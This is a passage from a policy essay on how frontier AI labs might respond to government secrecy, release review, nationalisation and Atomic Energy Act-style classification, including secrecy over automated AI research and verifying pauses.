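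A legal duty of secrecy would still change a lot. A company can decide to publish an old method or share it with a university, but if the method were a state secret, officials would have to agree. Researchers also take ideas with them when they move between labs. This is normally a civil matter, but it could become a crime if the new employer weren't cleared to know those ideas.

Meta would have the most trouble accepting wider secrecy. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Published weights reveal much of a model's design, though not everything about how the developer trained it. Zuckerberg also defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", which is hard to reconcile with state secrecy about methods.

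### Review before publication or release

The evidence on prepublication review comes from narrow fields. Anthropic promised in June to show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let officials help decide what to say about their discoveries in cryptography. But Altman called encryption a special case, and neither company has offered to send the government its ordinary papers on machine learning. Google reportedly joined the cryptography pause but has not explained its position, so one can say little more than that it might accept wider secrecy.

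The evidence on delays is better. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners, hoping to avoid what had just happened to Anthropic. It released the model publicly in July after tests and negotiations with the Commerce Department. OpenAI is therefore almost certainly the developer that Mayer Brown left unnamed. Because it accepted the delay of a few weeks under an obvious threat, this is stronger evidence that OpenAI will comply than that it approves.

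Anthropic has gone further by asking Congress for a power to block releases. Amodei told CFR that the company had also chosen to hold back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure about safety and did not want to start a race. Claude could otherwise have launched before ChatGPT.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in July. He wrote that AI with all the abilities of the human brain was probably only a few years away. Axios reports that he wanted labs to share models with a new standards body up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

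Hassabis's proposal is stricter than Google's plan of the previous month, which gave the regulator no explicit power to stop a release. But he wrote the essay in a personal capacity, and Google does not have to follow it.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Altman, Amodei and Hassabis as agreeing that there should be bodies that could limit access to systems they considered too dangerous. That is a generous reading of OpenAI's position, since its June plan left the final decision on release with the company.

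A month is also the delay that Zuckerberg said could threaten American leadership. But in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he acknowledged that taking more time might be safer if American labs were more than a few months ahead, and that the government might deserve "some period of advantage in using advanced systems". He wanted the government to get this advantage through access during training, so that nobody else would have to wait.

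Long delays also harm safety. Amodei told CFR that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people have used it. If he is right, serious faults can go unnoticed for a long time in a model that only cleared officials may use, because too few people are trying unusual things with it. A few weeks of testing followed by a gradual release would find more problems than a year of use by those officials alone.

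### Nationalisation and a "Manhattan Project"

Some executives take the possibility of nationalisation seriously. Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, warned in June 2026 that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs, as quoted by Fortune (2026). The leaders of the four companies have mostly avoided addressing it directly.

Altman defers to the government more than the others do, but his deference has limits that are partly the same as Anthropic's. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he believes an elected government should rank above "unelected private companies". But he called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent", and promised that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal.

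Futurism quotes Altman as saying that he had thought about nationalisation, but that it "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". We can't tell from this forecast whether he would mind. The podcaster Casey Newton thought Altman did not want it, at least for now. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's national-security partnerships, said "We control which models we deploy".

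In July OpenAI was considering giving the government a 5 percent stake. Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026) suggested this could improve relations with the administration and reduce public anger. A 5 percent owner gets some of the profits but very little control. The offer might even make nationalisation less likely, by giving politicians something to show voters.

Amodei is more suspicious of the state. In his June essay, he worried that AI would soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He feared that someone could use it to seize power very quickly or in secret, which a secret government project would make easier. He proposed instead a coalition of democracies in which each country would keep authority over its own affairs.

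But he also wrote that the most powerful systems might soon look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", which could require much stricter measures than the aviation-style rules he proposed for today's models. He did not describe those measures. Governments usually keep a lot of information about nuclear materials secret, so Anthropic may one day have to accept more secrecy than it has asked for.

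At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he had long dreamed of an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the world's best scientists would take the final steps together. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces his answer. CERN shares its results with the world, and Hassabis also wanted philosophers, economists and social scientists involved. An American Manhattan Project for people with American clearances would be nearly the opposite. Hassabis would also support a pause if every major developer joined. The journalist Robert Wright replied that this was easy to say, because nobody expected the others to agree.

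Zuckerberg rejects the idea most clearly. In Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) he said he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others discuss. He argues in his essay that no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, because people want different things, and that many competing systems would keep each other in check. A national project would put the most powerful system in one place under one owner.

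Public ownership and secrecy don't have to go together. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) want publicly owned models that serve democratic values instead of profits. Such a public laboratory could publish its work. Private companies, meanwhile, have built secret military aircraft for decades.

### What the labs would gain and lose

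Secrecy about methods is fairly good for business. The government would help guard the secrets that Amodei values at $100 million each, and might pay part of the cost. A cleared lab could also win secret contracts. New competitors would find it harder to enter the market because they would need secure buildings and vetted staff before they had any customers, which could be worth a lot to OpenAI and Anthropic.

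Secrecy about products would badly hurt the labs' business, because they can't sell a product to hundreds of millions of people if it is a state secret. Foreign customers would be the first to lose access, as they did in June. Google and Meta would suffer most because they sell to almost every country, and Meta wants to offer AI agents to billions of people, many of them for free.

Investors would also struggle to value a company whose best work they could not see. This matters especially to OpenAI and Anthropic, because both have been preparing to sell shares to the public.

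Wider secrecy would take away researchers' chance to publish, which many of them care about. Amodei told CFR that Anthropic had published all its work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and cited this as evidence of the company's commitment to safety. Some researchers might also refuse to work under military control. During the Pentagon dispute, 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed a letter urging their companies not to let the government use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The letter wasn't about secrecy, but its signatories would probably ask what a secret project was for.

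A rule that binds every lab would be easier to accept than a request to one of them. If security slows only one lab by 10 percent, its rivals overtake it, but the labs keep their order if they all slow by the same amount. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, and added that a country is much better off doing research at 90 percent speed than having it stolen immediately.

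The argument works if the extra security prevents theft. At 90 percent speed, American labs would lose a little over a month of progress each year. If Chinese labs kept their current pace, the slowdown would take about six years to erase a lead of seven or eight months. But if Chinese labs are catching up mainly through their own research and distillation, the extra security would slow American labs while doing less to protect their lead.

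### Three proposals from outside the labs

Aschenbrenner has proposed the most drastic measures. In the chapter "Lock Down the Labs" he calls for data centres to be cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in the windowless, shielded rooms that governments use for secret documents. They would need clearances, accept constant monitoring and have much less freedom to leave their jobs. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran.

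He doubts that companies could do this alone. A security expert told him that even after a crash programme by a private lab, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority. Getting the chance of theft below 10 percent would more or less require a government project, because only the government can vet people thoroughly enough and threaten them with prison for leaks.

Aschenbrenner also uses an example from the Second World War. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite incorrectly, had no correct figures to compare with theirs, and chose heavy water instead, a choice that badly hurt the German programme.

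The story shows that keeping one result secret can matter enormously. But Fermi's silence worked partly through luck, because a competent German measurement would have made it useless. Chinese labs now have many skilled researchers who check ideas by experiment, so an American lab could usually expect secrecy to delay them by months rather than years.

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, makes a more moderate proposal. He is a political scientist who has written books about the harms of government secrecy, so he is not an obvious person to ask for more of it. He would sort models into tiers:

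- Low-risk models would stay unregulated, apart from minimal public disclosure.
- Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish information and evaluate safety, while the state enforced secrecy for sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms.
- High-risk models, and the methods for building them, would be state secrets. Developers would use data centres audited by the government and staff with clearances.

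This would leave most of the industry alone, but deciding what belongs in the top tier would be difficult. Arnold's criteria include autonomous decisions and strategic planning, which customers also want from an AI agent. Applying the criteria strictly would make the labs' best products state secrets, but if officials exempted products, subscribers, including spies, could still learn a good deal from using them.

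The historian Philip Zelikow, who directed the staff of the 9/11 Commission, has argued for a public-private partnership. The labs would probably like this best, because they could keep their owners and their ordinary business while working with the government on the most dangerous systems. OpenAI and Anthropic already do something close to this. But the partnership would not be very equal, because the government can cut off a company's sales, and the terms could change quickly, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon.

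### The Atomic Energy Act

American officials can ordinarily classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it, so they can't ordinarily classify an idea that a private lab has paid for and discovered. The Atomic Energy Act is the main exception, which makes it the strongest legal model for secrecy about AI.

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and rewrote it in 1954. Under the act, practically all information about designing nuclear weapons, producing the material for them and using that material for energy is "Restricted Data" until the government releases it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is restricted without an official having to decide that a particular fact is secret. On the government's reading, the restriction covers even physics that someone works out alone at home.

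The government tested this reading in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* wanted to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had put it together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication for several months. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the First Amendment allows such a rule.

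An AI version might automatically classify new methods for training models above a certain level of ability. This would suit automated research because results would be secret from the start, without an official having to review each one. If AI agents produce thousands of results a day, officials can't read them all.

But the comparison fails in important ways. In 1946 the government owned nearly all American nuclear facilities and had few civilian customers, while AI developers serve customers all over the world. A bomb also requires uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make and fairly easy to guard. AI requires chips, and companies already own millions of them.

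Nuclear weapons information is also easier to separate from other knowledge, since most people never need to know how to build a hydrogen bomb. A method that makes an AI model better at planning a cyberattack may also make it better at writing ordinary software, and a broad AI secrecy law would cover much of what universities teach. Congress loosened the nuclear rules in 1954 so that private companies could build power stations, but an AI law would need such exceptions from the start.

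Finally, other countries already know most of the basics. A law that keeps new methods out of American journals can't classify what a lab in Hangzhou has discovered, so it would be most useful for the few methods that only American labs know, and only while no one else knows them.

### Automated AI research

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which gave unusually detailed figures on how much the company's models were helping to build their successors. It reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's systems in May, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic conceded that the increase in code almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because more code is not necessarily better code.

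The experiments were more informative. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

Another test concerned a problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

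Claude was weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and a judge, itself a Claude model, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's in 64 percent of them. At 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. So in the spring of 2026, Claude could do much of the work of AI research, but people still had to direct it.

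Anthropic published all this without giving away its weights or explaining how to train such a model. A rival could learn from the essay that automated research works, which is valuable, but not how to reproduce it. Anthropic also wanted people outside the industry to discuss what to do about automated research. The company would probably object if the government ordered it to stop publishing such figures, even if it agreed to keep the methods secret.

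The commercial arguments against secrecy are much weaker for automated AI research than for products. A lab that keeps a research-only model to itself loses few sales and may gain a larger lead. It would also need security clearances for fewer people as AI took over more of the work. Aschenbrenner estimated that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the key details of any one breakthrough. The labs might therefore accept secrecy most easily for automated research, where outsiders have the most reason to worry because a lab could build a dangerous system before anyone else knew about it.

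Using the same computers for secret research and for customers would be a practical obstacle. Aschenbrenner expects labs to run automated researchers on the large clusters that serve their customers, since these have the most chips. Those clusters would then need military security too, but a cluster cut off from the internet can't serve customers. A lab would have to reserve a lot of computing power for secret research or accept weaker protection.

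He considers the theft of an automated researcher the worst case, because China could immediately use it to improve its own models. China would still be short of chips, but good automated researchers might find ways to use the chips it has more efficiently, so this theft could do more lasting damage than the theft of an ordinary chatbot.

Zuckerberg thinks "the most dangerous scenario" for the balance of power is that leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He also argues that a lab will fall behind if it doesn't let AI direct substantial computing power towards improving itself. In theory, such a system could get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt and become more powerful than everyone else's AI combined.

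His plan to give the government partly trained models would let officials see how quickly a lab's models were improving well before a release. But he described it as early access to models on their way to the public, so it isn't clear that a lab would have to share a model meant only for its own research. Each shared copy would also be another one for a spy to steal. The public would learn nothing from the plan, so Meta's offer would reduce secrecy only between a lab and the government.

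Anthropic has a further reason to resist a classified national project. Favaro and Clark wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. They admitted that this would be hard to check, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. Any agreement would require each side to show the other something it would rather hide. If the American programme were secret, China would have little reason to believe that it had stopped.

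### Disclosure and security together

Anthropic wants labs to publish risk reports and give outside evaluators access, but it also wants much tighter security. OpenAI likewise wants both public safety plans and protection for secrets. These demands are mostly compatible, because the public needs to know what a model can do, what has gone wrong and how fast the models are improving, while spies mostly want the weights and the training methods.

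Arnold is right that publishing a safety report does nothing to stop espionage, but securing a data centre doesn't make the model inside it safe. His own middle tier combines public disclosure with secret weights and algorithms.

Evaluators are a harder case because they need to look closely at a model and how the lab trained it, and each additional person might leak something or have a laptop stolen. The lab could vet evaluators and make them work on its computers. If the government did the vetting, though, it could also keep out its critics. A lab would be more credible if several independent groups had access and could publish their conclusions without permission from the lab or the government.

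It is also hard to decide which safety research to publish. A better way for weak models to supervise strong ones would help every lab control its AI, so rivals should have it, but it might also help them train more capable models. Labs could publish most such work and delay the few results that would clearly help an attacker or a competitor abroad. But someone would have to judge each case, and a lab could easily withhold a commercial secret by calling it dangerous.

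Secrecy about the pace of automated research may cause the worst conflict. The United States kept the size of its nuclear stockpile secret for decades, although the number would not have helped anyone build a bomb. Officials might likewise decide that China should not know how quickly American AI is improving. Anthropic would then have to either stop publishing the figures it thinks everyone should be discussing or defy the government.
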